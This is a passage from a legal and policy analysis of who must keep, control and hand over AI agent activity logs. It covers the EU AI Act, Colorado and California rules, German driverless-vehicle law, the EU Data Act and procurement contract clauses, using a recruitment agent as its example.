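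A vendor can control logs that it does not physically possess. Many vendors store their logs on rented servers, where a cloud company stores and deletes the data on their instructions. It would be strange if these vendors lost control, and with it the duty to keep the logs, because the cloud company owns the disks. Vendors have less control over the copies that a cloud or model company keeps for abuse monitoring. AWS warns that customers cannot retrieve some of this data, so they control neither its storage nor its deletion.

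An export function makes the second case less clear. Suppose the employer can download the log from the vendor's dashboard but never does, and the vendor deletes its copy after 30 days. On a narrow reading, the employer controls only the copies it has downloaded, so it had no log to keep. On a broader reading, the employer controls any log it can obtain and store.

The broader reading fits the purpose of the duty better, because under the narrow reading a deployer could avoid the duty by doing nothing. The narrow reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of control, since the employer cannot stop the vendor from deleting the original log. If the instructions for use tell deployers to export the log, Article 26(1) has the same practical effect as the broader reading. An employer that has an export function should use it rather than rely on the narrow reading.

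Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, describes some providers as "retaining effective control over AI systems", for instance through a platform or web interface. This supports the view that the vendor of a hosted agent normally controls the agent's logs, but only by analogy, because the recital explains a ban on AI-generated intimate images and refers to control of the system, not of logs.

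The Commission's November 2026 guidelines on the Act's transparency rules support the same reading. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), they define a deployer by its responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, which "does not necessarily require technical control". An employer can therefore be the deployer of an agent whose logs it does not control. These guidelines do not cover log retention either. The Commission has announced further guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems, which could settle what control over a log means.

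The fourth case is narrower than it appears. The vendor's software sends each prompt and receives each output, so it could record both, even if the vendor claims that only the model provider has them. If Article 12 requires a record of those events and the software cannot make one, the vendor has failed to build a compliant system, whether or not the model provider has a copy.

The vendor and the employer cannot obtain records that never leave the model provider's servers. These can include the full reasoning text, the scores of safety classifiers and the intermediate steps of tools that the model provider runs itself. Whether these are logs "automatically generated" by the high-risk system is open to argument, because the model is a component of that system but the model provider's servers create some of these records for the model provider's own purposes. Either way, Articles 19 and 26(6)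 leave nobody responsible for keeping these records, because the vendor and the employer have no access to them.

Because the duty to keep logs covers only those under a company's control, it also gives companies a reason to avoid controlling them. A vendor could design its product to send logs straight to the customer without keeping a copy. This can be a sensible way to protect confidential data, but the vendor would still have to monitor the product after sale, investigate risks it learns about and run a quality management system that includes record-keeping. It would need some information from its customers to do this. A deployer has fewer such duties. It must monitor the agent on the basis of the instructions, but it could do so by watching a dashboard without storing anything.

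### The model provider's separate duties

Articles 19 and 26(6) do not bind a company that supplies only the model. The duties that affect its records are in Articles 25(4), 53 and 55.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53* requires model providers to write technical documentation that covers, among other things, the training and testing process and evaluation results. The AI Office can request this documentation, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that national authorities can ask the AI Office to request information for them. Model providers must also give information to the companies that build on their models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents, beginning with a general description of the model. This information can help the recruitment vendor decide what its software should record, but it doesn't cover what the model did in a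 particular hiring decision.

Article 25(4) is more useful for logs. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the system provider needs to comply with the Act. In the recruitment case, the vendor needs such an agreement with the model provider, and also with the calendar company if the calendar service counts as a tool used in the system. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

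This provision does not itself require the supplier to keep anything. If the vendor can log every prompt and output in its own software, the model provider can argue that the vendor does not need a second copy. The vendor has a better case for access to records it cannot create, such as a log of the steps taken by a tool on the model provider's servers. Even then, it would have to show that it needs those records to comply, which is difficult because Article 12 describes the required contents of logs only in general terms. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms for suppliers of tools, services and components.

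Article 55 also requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class that covers the most capable models, to track and document serious incidents and report relevant information about them to the AI Office. Providers must therefore preserve what they know about an incident once they have identified it. The article does not appear to require them to store every customer's prompts and outputs in case they matter later.

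Model providers can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply with these rules, but its provisions on responsibility do not change this allocation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8, which requires a provider to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and to give the people responsible adequate resources, including access to information. All of these roles are inside the provider's own organisation. An employee responsible for monitoring might need customer logs, but Commitment 8 does not entitle the recruitment vendor or the employer to them.

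None of these provisions appears to create a general duty for a model provider to keep its customers' agent logs. Some model providers store copies for 30 days, mostly because of their own policies, so a system provider that relies on those copies needs a contractual promise.

### What a log must contain

The Act sets minimum log contents for only one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. These systems must be able to record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For all other high-risk systems, Article 12 lists only the three purposes that logs must serve. It does not mention prompts, reasoning text, tool calls or approvals, so an agent's provider has to decide which of these it must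 log to serve those purposes.

If the recruitment agent's log omitted approvals, it would be hard to defend, because the employer could not use it to check whether recruiters had approved the invitations. It is less clear whether the log must include full reasoning text. That text can help explain a ranking, but a provider could argue that inputs, outputs and tool calls are enough to monitor risks.

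*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* shows how much can depend on such choices. The paper simulates a four-step agent in which an early retrieval of information has the largest effect on the outcome and a later tool call usually acts on what was retrieved. It compares two methods of identifying the responsible step over 60 runs. The first selects the last step that still affected the outcome, and it identified the tool call in all 60 runs. The second measures how much the outcome changes when a step is repeated while the random choices in later steps stay the same, and it identified the retrieval in 52 runs.

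According to the paper, both answers are defensible because the methods address different questions. It proposes that providers record the random values behind an agent's choices, so that an investigator can replay a run and change one step at a time. The simulation shows that a complete list of tool calls may not be enough to explain a decision, and Article 12 does not clearly require logs to include the random values as well. Because the simulation is deliberately simple, it does not show how often the methods would disagree about real agents.

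Harmonised standards are supposed to supply more detail. The Commission requests these European standards and then cites them in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The European standard for logging, prEN 18229-1, also covers transparency and human oversight, but it is a draft and so creates no presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 24970 is the international counterpart on AI system logging. An international standard creates a presumption only if the European standards bodies adopt it and the Commission cites it. The European Parliament and Council named delays in preparing standards as one of the problems that led to the Omnibus.

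A logging standard could divide practical tasks between provider and deployer, for example by having the provider define the event types and the deployer configure storage. But it could not move the legal duty to keep logs. The presumption of conformity covers requirements for the system, such as Article 12, while Articles 19 and 26(6) impose duties on whichever companies control the logs. A vendor whose manual cites a standard and assigns storage to the customer must still keep any logs under the vendor's control.

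### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as the recruitment agent, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so a provider may have to decide for itself what Article 12 requires before an approved standard exists. The rules for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine those providers since 2 August 2026.

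An agent that is already on the market may be exempt from the logging duties for longer. Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system placed on the market or put into service before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. If the recruitment vendor starts selling its agent in 2026 and never makes such a change, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) would not apply to it in December 2027. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to the European Commission.

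How long this exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. Agent vendors often replace the underlying model, and a new model can alter which applicants the agent prefers even if the rest of the software stays the same. Switching to another company's model would be hard to present as a minor change, while a small update from the same company might not count as significant. Vendors should keep a dated record of these changes, because they may need it to show that the exemption still applies.

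For some regulated products, the duties may never apply in full. Under Article 2(13), which the Omnibus added, the Commission can limit certain requirements where other EU product law already gives equivalent or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers. It can limit Articles 12, 13 and 19, among others, but not Article 26. The maker of an AI medical device could therefore have a reduced logging duty while a hospital that uses the device must still keep the logs under its control. For a separate group of products that includes motor vehicles, Article 2(2) already excludes the logging articles.

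The delay also affects the right to an explanation in Article 86, which lets people ask a deployer to explain certain decisions based on a high-risk system with a listed use. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out that this right has applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the Act requires the logs that could support an explanation. The Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a deployer might argue that the right has little effect until December 2027. If that argument fails, an applicant whom the recruitment agent rejected in 2026 could be entitled to an explanation, even though neither the vendor nor the employer had a duty under the Act to keep the log.

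## Checking which other laws name a log keeper

Under the AI Act, the duty to keep a log depends on who controls the log, but other legislators name the keeper. Colorado requires both the developer and the deployer of a decision-making system to keep records, California requires employers to keep them, and Germany requires the operator of a driverless vehicle to do so. The two American laws can apply to the recruitment agent if it screens applicants in those states. The German rule cannot, but it shows how a legislator can divide the same duties in more detail.

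| Law | Who must keep records | Minimum period | Who can obtain information | If a supplier holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | System provider and deployer, each for logs under its control | Six months | Authorities, by reasoned request to the system provider | A deployer has no duty to keep logs it does not control |
| Colorado SB26-189 | Developer and deployer | Three years | The attorney general enforces the act; the person affected receives a description of the decision | The developer must pass on what the deployer needs for its disclosures, or tell it that something is missing |
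| California employment regulations | Employers and other covered entities | Four years | The Civil Rights Department, when it investigates a complaint | The employer still has the duty; some vendors may share it |
| German Road Traffic Act, section 1g | The vehicle's operator | None in the section itself | Two kinds of authority, and people with accident claims | The manufacturer must make it possible for the operator to store the data |

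### Colorado: records from both developer and deployer

On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed SB26-189, which replaces the state's 2024 AI act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" in fields such as employment, housing and lending. An output has this influence if it is more than a minimal factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people. The act would therefore cover the recruitment agent's choice of the strongest applicant, but not its calendar booking, because routine scheduling is excluded. An agent that only summarised the CVs for a recruiter, without scoring or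 ranking anyone, would be entirely outside the act.

A deployer must keep "records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years after the decision. The act's examples are version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of changes made to reduce risks. The act does not mention prompts, outputs or tool calls, so a deployer might conclude that it can delete the activity log.

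That would be risky, because the deployer may have to prove that it met its other duties. Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, it must describe the decision and the technology's role in it. It must also offer human review on request, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be able to understand the main factors behind the system's output and must not simply accept it. An employer would struggle to show that it described a ranking accurately if it no longer had the ranking, so it should keep at least the inputs, the ranking and the recruiter's approval. The case for keeping the full reasoning text is weaker.

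The developer must keep its own records for three years, including version identifiers, changelogs and the notices it sends to deployers about material updates. If the recruitment vendor changes the underlying model in a way likely to affect the rankings, it must notify the employer and keep a copy of the notice.

The developer must keep each record for three years after creating it, while the deployer's three years start from the decision. Suppose the vendor sends an update notice in January 2027, and the employer uses that version to reject an applicant in December 2029. The vendor could delete its copy of the notice in January 2030, but the employer would have to keep its records of the decision until December 2032. Employers should therefore save each notice when it arrives.

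The act is less helpful when the developer holds information about a particular decision. A developer must give deployers the information reasonably necessary for their disclosures to the people affected, in a form that protects trade secrets, and must tell deployers if it withholds any. The deployer must provide details such as the system's version and the sources of personal data only to the extent that the developer has supplied them. A rejected applicant could therefore receive an incomplete answer even if the employer passed on everything it had.

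Model providers can count as developers too. The act covers companies that make a component designed, marketed, configured or contracted for use in a covered system, but excludes a supplier that does not actually know about the integration. A model provider that signs a contract for a hiring product would probably be a developer, while one that sells general API access to an unknown customer probably would not. The developer's record duty concerns documentation and updates, so it would not require either provider to keep the employer's prompts.

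Under Colorado law, a company that builds an agent only for internal use is not a developer, but it still has a deployer's duties. Under the AI Act, the same company would have the duties of both provider and deployer.

Only the attorney general can enforce the record duties. Until 2030, a company normally has 60 days to correct a violation, if the attorney general considers that possible. This grace period may be of little use to a company that failed to keep records, because although it can send a missing notice late, it cannot recreate a deleted log.

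The act also gives both companies a reason to keep evidence for their own defence. In discrimination cases under state law, courts must apportion fault between the developer and the deployer. Contract terms that protect either company from liability for its own discriminatory acts are generally void. A vendor that keeps no record of how its agent ranked applicants may struggle to show that the employer caused the discrimination. The companies can still agree on who stores the logs, since the act does not restrict their other contract terms.

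### California: the employer keeps the data

California's rules apply only to employment, but they cover more of the activity log. Employers and other covered entities must keep employment records, including automated-decision data, for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The rules took effect on 1 October 2025 (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, 2025).

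The regulations define this data to include an automated system's inputs and outputs, as well as data used to customise the system for a particular employer. For the recruitment agent, that would include the five CVs and the resulting ranking. The four years run from the creation of the record or from the personnel decision, whichever is later. This avoids the problem in Colorado, where a record about the system can expire long before the records of a decision that relied on it.

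The employer must keep the rankings for four years even if the vendor controls the log. If the vendor deletes them after 30 days and the employer never exported them, the employer lacks records it had to keep. It therefore needs to export the rankings regularly or have the vendor promise by contract to keep them.

The regulations also define "agent", but they mean a person or company that acts for an employer, and they treat this agent as an employer. A vendor that screens applicants for an employer could therefore have to keep records itself. A vendor that only licenses software for the employer to run has a better argument that it is not an agent. Many hosted recruitment products are in between, because the vendor's software does the screening but the employer chooses the criteria and makes the final decision. The vendor might not accept this duty, so the safest arrangement is for the employer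 to hold a complete copy of the records.

An employer that recruits in Colorado, California and the EU would do better to set each log's retention period according to the applicants it concerns. If it applied the four-year period everywhere, it might keep some applicants' data for longer than European data protection law allows. The log then needs a field for the applicant's location or the relevant vacancy.

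### Germany: a detailed rule for driverless vehicles

Germany's Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), covers data from vehicles that can operate without a driver within an approved area. Section 1g of the act, last amended in May 2026, requires the vehicle's operator (*Halter*) to store data. The operator is usually the person or company that runs the vehicle at its own expense, so its position resembles that of an AI agent's deployer.

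The operator must store 13 kinds of data, including the vehicle's position, speed, software version and any commands sent to it from outside. It must store this data when a human supervisor intervenes, an accident or near miss occurs, the vehicle swerves or changes lanes unexpectedly, or the vehicle's operation is disrupted. The manufacturer must equip the vehicle so that the operator can store the data, and must explain the privacy settings in plain language.

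The section also specifies who may obtain the data from the operator:

- The Federal Motor Transport Authority may demand it to monitor the vehicle's safety. It must delete the data once it no longer needs it, and at the latest three years after the vehicle goes out of operation.
- The authority that approves the operating area may demand it to check that the area is suitable and that the operator meets the conditions of the approval. The same deletion rule applies.
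- Other people may demand it if they need it to bring or defend a claim after an accident that involved the vehicle. They may use it only for this purpose and must delete it, at the latest, when the claim expires.

This rule resolves several questions that the AI Act leaves open. An operator cannot avoid the duty by leaving all the data with the manufacturer, and the manufacturer cannot sell a vehicle that prevents the operator from storing the data. If a similar rule applied to the recruitment agent, the vendor would have to provide a working way to store the log, not just a dashboard of recent runs, and the employer would have to use it. A rejected applicant with a legal claim could also ask the employer directly for the relevant entries, a right that the AI Act's logging provisions do not give applicants.

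But section 1g does not specify how long the operator must keep its own copy. Its time limits apply to the authorities and claimants who receive the data. The transport ministry can regulate the technical details of storage by ordinance, including its timing and the data formats.

Section 63a of the same act, which covers automated vehicles that still have a driver, shows why the place of storage also matters. As enacted in 2017, it required the vehicle to store certain data but did not name a person or company responsible for storage. In *Datenspeicher nach § 63 a StVG*, the German motoring club ADAC objects to storing the data only inside the vehicle, because someone would have to pay an expert or a garage to read it. The club also says that deleting the data there when the legal period ends or the owner sells the vehicle is barely practicable. Anthropic's Cowork had a similar problem when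 it stored conversation histories only on users' computers.

The comparison between vehicles and AI agents is limited. A vehicle is a single machine with an identifiable operator, and it needs official approval before driving itself on public roads. The recruitment agent's records are created on several companies' servers, and its vendor cannot give the employer reasoning text that the model provider never releases. A rule for agents would therefore have to cover the model provider, which has no counterpart in section 1g.

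Storing data only after certain events would also work badly for many agents. A collision or an emergency manoeuvre is usually obvious at the time, but an unfair rejection looks like any other completed task until the applicant complains, perhaps months later. If the recruitment agent kept detailed records only when something visibly went wrong, it would probably discard the evidence this applicant needed. Agent logs also contain much more text written by other people, such as CVs and emails, so giving claimants the whole record would be harder to justify.

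### Exporting logs under the EU Data Act

A deployer in the EU may also be able to obtain logs from a hosted product under the Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, which has applied since September 2025 and includes rules that help customers switch cloud providers. These rules cover "data processing services", which can include software used over the internet. A standard hosted agent would usually qualify, although some of the rules do not apply to products built mainly for one customer. The European Commission proposed changes to the switching rules in November 2025, so deployers should check the current version.

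When a customer switches providers, the old provider must let the customer take its "exportable data", which is the input and output data, including metadata, that the customer's use of the service generated directly or indirectly. For the recruitment agent, the employer has a strong claim to the recruiter's requests, the agent's answers and the time of each exchange. The employer can also argue that its use indirectly generated the tool calls and their results. However, the Data Act does not mention agent logs, and a vendor might treat these steps as part of the product's internal workings.

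The definition excludes trade secrets of the provider or a third party, and data protected by intellectual property rights. The vendor is most likely to rely on this exception for its system prompt, scaffolding rules and safety filter scores. The model provider could make a similar claim about reasoning text. These records may be the most useful for explaining a ranking, so an employer could receive a complete list of the agent's actions with very little information about the reasons for them.

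The vendor's contract must list every category of internal data that the vendor will withhold from a departing customer to protect trade secrets, and these exclusions must not impede or delay the switch. A deployer can therefore compare the list with its own inventory before signing. If the list includes "agent execution data", for example, the deployer should ask whether that covers tool calls and, if it does, negotiate an exception.

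Timing is a bigger obstacle, because the main export right applies when a customer moves to another provider or to its own systems, which is too late for entries that the vendor deleted after 30 days. The Data Act does not require the vendor to keep data for later export. Article 34 extends several switching rules to customers that use two services in parallel, so an employer with a separate cloud archive could argue that it may export its logs regularly without leaving the vendor. This argument is plausible but uncertain, because the article is meant to make services work together and does not mention record-keeping.

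A customer can also lose logs by switching. The contract must give the customer at least 30 days after the transition to retrieve its data, and must guarantee that the vendor will then fully erase the customer's exportable data. The vendor could argue that this Data Act erasure rule overrides the AI Act's six-month minimum, because other EU law can override that minimum. An employer that is leaving should export everything it can before the retrieval period ends, including logs less than six months old.

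A right to regular exports could also add to the employer's own duties. On the broader reading of control under the AI Act, an employer that never used this right would find it harder to claim it had no log to keep.

### The division recommended in the Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), recommends that agent developers build the logging, deployers configure and protect it, and whoever operates the orchestration layer keep it coherent. This guidance is not binding. The document describes the Consensus as "not a policy document", and its companion report on agents, which contains this division of duties, sets no retention period.

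The companion report is more specific than the AI Act about what developers should record. Its list includes the parameters of each tool call, how the agent broke its goal into steps, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. The recruitment vendor would therefore record whether the agent considered inviting a different applicant first, and which parts of the CVs changed its choice. Developers should also give users a way to inspect what the agent did on their behalf. A recruiter could then notice a wrong invitation without waiting for an audit, provided the model's written reasons are accurate.

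Bengio and colleagues recommend that deployers use the logs for monitoring and alerts to support incident response. They also note Google's warning that attackers may target the logs because they can contain sensitive tool parameters and user inputs. An employer that copies every CV into a log archive should protect that archive at least as well as its personnel files.

The recommendation about orchestration would matter if the recruitment agent delegated a qualifications check to another company's agent. If the vendor's software coordinates both agents, the vendor would be responsible for linking their records, for example by attaching the same task number to each. If the employer built the coordinating software, the employer would be responsible. None of the laws in the table specifically assigns this task, so the guidance is useful here even though nobody has to follow it.

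Bengio and colleagues claim that regulators and standards bodies are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct a system's decisions. The laws in the table only partly support this claim. Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic recording but does not mention tamper evidence, and Colorado's act does not include the inputs or outputs of individual decisions in its examples of records.

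The report's practical guidance on auditability also gives no task to model providers or cloud companies, although its guidance on agent identity does. Under the identity guidance, model providers should supply information about a model's origin and flag material changes to it. This information would help the recruitment vendor record which model its agent used, but it would not preserve prompts or reasoning text on the model provider's servers.

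## Closing the gaps by contract

A contract can require the recruitment vendor to give the employer a copy of a log that the vendor controls, and it can require logging for an agent that is not high-risk. The AI Act requires neither. A contract can also specify which logs each party controls, a question the Act leaves open.

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), written for public bodies that buy AI systems, is a useful starting point. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page also offers a light version for AI that is not high-risk. Both versions are voluntary, and the Commission calls the high-risk text a working document rather than its official position. *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes the clauses as a helpful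 reference for private companies too. But it notes that they largely track the Act and that the parties still have to write much of the detail.

The table compares the high-risk version with what a buyer of an AI agent needs. A legal hold is an instruction to suspend the deletion of records that may be needed in a proceeding or investigation.

| Point to settle | What the model clauses provide | What the buyer should add |
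|---|---|---|
| Events captured | Events that help identify risks or substantial modifications | A list of events and fields |
| Format | Nothing specific to logs | A machine-readable file with a description of each field |
| Delivery | Real-time access, as an option | Regular delivery to the buyer's own archive |
| Retention | The duration of the contract, for logs under the supplier's control | A fixed period for each entry |
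| Legal hold | Nothing | A duty to stop deletion on notice |
| Changes to logging | Updated documentation, at least after each substantial modification | Notice before the change |
| Authorities' requests | Internal procedures for communicating with authorities | A deadline and a named contact |
| Audit | One audit per calendar year or in relation to a substantial modification | Access to records that subcontractors hold |
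| Cost | No extra fee by default, with special rules for audits | A price for storage beyond the agreed period |
| End of the contract | Handover of the logs "without delay" | A date, a test of the files and proof of deletion |

### Events, identifiers and format

A contract can list the events to be logged or describe them in general terms. A general description still applies after product updates and takes less time to negotiate. A list is easier to check but goes out of date when the vendor adds a tool. The parties can keep the list in an annex that the vendor must update with each new tool.

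The model clauses take the general approach and cover less than Article 12 of the Act. They include events that point to a risk or a substantial modification, but do not mention monitoring by the deployer. A city council that used them to buy the recruitment agent could therefore find it harder to insist on a log field for the recruiter's approval.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses an invented case to show what can happen when fields are missing. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For emails with attachments, its policy requires the authorisation server, which issues permissions, to hold an approved permission naming the recipient and the attachment. For one such email, the agent's log shows that someone clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the server's complete log contains no permission, which disproves the firm's claim.

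For another email, the agent's log has no reference to a permission and no correlation identifier, the label that links entries about the same action in different logs. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour during a storage migration. An auditor therefore cannot tell whether anyone approved the email. Zhao argues that reporting a violation would be a mistake, because the permission may have existed.

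The recruitment contract should therefore require one identifier that appears in the model call, the tool request and, if the calendar company accepts it, the calendar entry. Without it, the employer would have to match invitations by time and recipient, even if it held every log. This matching may fail if the agent books two interviews with the same applicant within a minute.

A contract that cites a standard still needs its own list of the fields to be logged. Zhao examines a draft internet standard on agent identity whose seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A vendor that logged only those fields could show that its agent sent an invitation, but not to whom.

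The deployer should also give the agent its own account before blaming the vendor for an incomplete log. In Zhao's case, the mail system shows four emails from the agent's account and the agent's log shows three, but nobody can say who sent the fourth because people may have used the same account.

The model clauses let the buyer choose a common file format for data sets used to develop the system, but not for logs. A supplier could hand over a year of logs as page images and argue that it had complied. The buyer should import a sample of the logs during the first month, while the supplier still has a reason to fix any problems.

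### Delivery, retention and legal holds

The vendor can offer access to the logs through a dashboard, scheduled exports or a continuous feed. A dashboard costs little and doesn't create a second copy of applicants' data. A feed gives the employer a copy it can still use if the vendor deletes the logs or the two are in dispute, but the employer must protect that copy and, for a high-risk agent, keep it for at least six months. Employers that may have to defend hiring decisions should choose the feed or scheduled exports.

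Under the model clauses, a council that does not choose the option of real-time access is entitled to the logs only when the contract ends. If a rejected applicant complained in the second year of a four-year contract, the council could rely on the supplier's duty to provide all information needed to demonstrate compliance, but the supplier might argue that this duty does not cover the applicant's log entries. An optional clause on explaining individual decisions would be more useful, because it covers all the information required to explain a particular output. The Finnish text of the light version (European Commission, 2025) includes a similar duty without marking it as optional, so the default terms on this point can be better for a buyer of lower-risk AI.

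Keeping logs for the duration of the contract is simple, but how long each entry is kept then depends on when it was created. In a six-year contract, the supplier would store the first applicants' CVs for six years, while in a three-month trial no entry would be older than three months at handover. A fixed period that starts when each entry is created avoids both problems and can follow the time limits for claims in each place where the employer recruits.

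A legal hold has to override this schedule. Employers will want a broad hold at first, since they may not yet know which entries matter. Vendors will want it limited to certain people and dates because of storage costs and privacy. The contract could allow a broad hold for the first month and require the employer to narrow it afterwards. It should also name someone at the vendor who can stop automatic deletion, because if the employer's letter goes to the sales team, the entries may be deleted before anyone acts on it.

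The vendor should forward the hold to the model provider on the day it arrives. Anthropic and OpenAI keep most unflagged content for at most about 30 days by default, so a complaint that arrives in the fourth week leaves little time before the content is deleted.

### Changes to logging

Suppliers update agents often and can reasonably object to giving notice of every change. Deployers mainly need notice when a change removes a field from the logs, shortens a retention period or moves the logs to another company. Under the model clauses, the supplier must update the documentation at least after each substantial modification, but it might argue that dropping one field is not substantial. The deployer might then discover the change only when someone needs that field for an investigation.

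The contract should also require an alert when logging stops for any reason. The *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), warns that intruders are known to tamper with logging or disable it.

### Authorities, audits and costs

When an authority asks about the recruitment agent, the employer may need the vendor's help to answer in time. The vendor could reply directly to the authority, which is faster and protects its trade secrets, or reply through the employer, so that the employer knows what the authority has received. Either can work if the contract sets a deadline. If the contract requires only "reasonable assistance", the vendor might take a month over a request that the employer has to answer in ten days.

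In the high-risk model clauses, the article on audits is much more detailed than the article on logs. The supplier must provide information, make staff available for interviews and give access to its premises. The buyer may appoint an independent auditor, sets a reasonable deadline for fixing any defects, and may publish the audit's conclusions.

A vendor with hundreds of customers has good reason to resist hundreds of separate audits, especially if the same servers hold several customers' data. It may instead offer one independent report that all of them can read. That is a fair compromise if the report covers the logs. A general security report might show that the vendor encrypts its servers but not whether the agent records approvals.

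The buyer pays the auditor, and pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its work on the audit, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit shows that the supplier failed to meet its obligations. The supplier cannot suspend its other duties because of a dispute over the fee. It also cannot charge extra for the remaining work under the clauses, including handing over logs, unless the parties agree otherwise.

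Vendors will probably include these costs in the subscription price, so customers that never ask for a log will pay too. Charging for each export seems fairer, but it gives an employer a reason to skip exports when its budget is tight, and the missing months of logs may matter later.

### The end of the contract

Many deployers will have an export button but no promise from the supplier to deliver the logs. If the button works only while the subscription is active, an employer that misses a payment could lose access to the evidence it needs for a dispute with that supplier. The model clauses avoid this by requiring the supplier to hand over the logs after the contract ends, whether or not the buyer can still log in.

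The clauses do not require the supplier to delete its own copy of the logs afterwards. The buyer can demand the destruction of its data sets and evidence that it was done, but the clauses define data sets as those used to develop the system. Ordinary logs would be covered only if the supplier had used them for development.

The vendor should delete its copy only after it has delivered the files and the employer has checked that they open and contain the agreed fields. An employer that confirms deletion before checking the files may find that they contain the agent's requests but not the calendar service's replies. If the agent is high-risk, the vendor must also keep the newest entries under its control until they are at least six months old, so a promise to delete everything on the contract's last day would conflict with the Act.

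### Promises that stop at the system provider

The model clauses bind only the supplier, which is usually the system provider but sometimes a reseller that controls no logs. The audit article covers the supplier's own staff and premises. The technical documentation must describe any models or tools from other companies and their licences. The buyer can therefore learn about the vendor's contract with the model provider but gains no rights under it.

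| What the vendor promises the employer | What it can deliver alone | What it needs from another company |
|---|---|---|
| To keep prompts, outputs and tool requests | All of them, if its own software records them | Nothing |
| To keep the full reasoning text | Whatever the model provider returns | The model provider's agreement to return or store the rest |
| To suspend deletion | A hold on its own logs | Matching holds from the model provider and the calendar company |
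| To give notice of logging changes | Notice of its own changes | Early notice from the model provider |
| To allow an audit | Access to its own systems | Audit rights at the model provider |
| To delete everything at the end | Deletion of its own copies | Deletion by the others, subject to their exceptions |

Article 25(4) of the Act helps the vendor of a high-risk agent negotiate these terms, because it requires the vendor's suppliers to agree in writing to the assistance the vendor needs to comply.

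The model providers' published retention terms do not include what the last column lists. Most of the retention periods are maximums, so a vendor that promises the employer six months of prompts has to store them itself. The vendor also cannot promise that the model provider will keep nothing, because even zero data retention has exceptions.

Anthropic and OpenAI deliver logs through their compliance services, but only as a feature of certain plans. A company can change such a feature by editing its documentation, as AWS did with Bedrock in 2026. A deployer that depends on one should ask for a contract term that keeps it available for the whole subscription.

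### Bargaining power

A small employer that signs up on a website will rarely be able to negotiate any of these terms. Most larger deployers' contracts are confidential, so it is hard to establish how often they include log or audit rights. Slaughter and May consider it unclear whether buyers will be able to impose the light version of the model clauses, because it goes beyond what the Act requires of the supplier.

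The light version of the EU model clauses keeps the logging duties but drops the audit article. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, expects most public purchases of AI to start from the light version and warns that buyers unfamiliar with the fuller text may ask for too little. Part of his criticism no longer applies, since the 2025 light version requires suppliers to correct defects, but public bodies that start from it would still have to add an audit right themselves.

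In practice, most small deployers therefore choose among existing products and subscription plans. Before buying, they can compare which events each plan records, how long it keeps them and whether it allows exports, which is easier than negotiating changes afterwards.

### The Microsoft precedent

Microsoft's security logs show how a default can change for customers who never negotiated. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US panel of government and industry experts, found that the State Department was the first victim to notice. Its security team had written an alert based on a log of mailbox access. Microsoft included that log only in a premium service, which came with the department's more expensive licence,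 so customers on cheaper licences could not have set up the same alert.

On 19 July 2023, about a month after the State Department contacted it, Microsoft promised standard customers the mailbox log and more than 30 other types of log at no extra cost. The announcement, *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, also raised their default retention period from 90 to 180 days.

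Microsoft attributed the change to its cooperation with customers and CISA, whose director said they had worked on the issue for over a year. According to Security Magazine's *CISA and Microsoft partner to expand access to logging capabilities* (2023), CISA had spent several years identifying important logs that cost extra. TechTarget's *Microsoft to expand free cloud logging following recent hacks* instead presents the announcement as a response to a week of criticism. Both accounts are plausible, since CISA's work probably determined which logs Microsoft made free, and the breach and criticism probably determined when. If so, even a government agency with a strong case could not get the change until there was a public failure.

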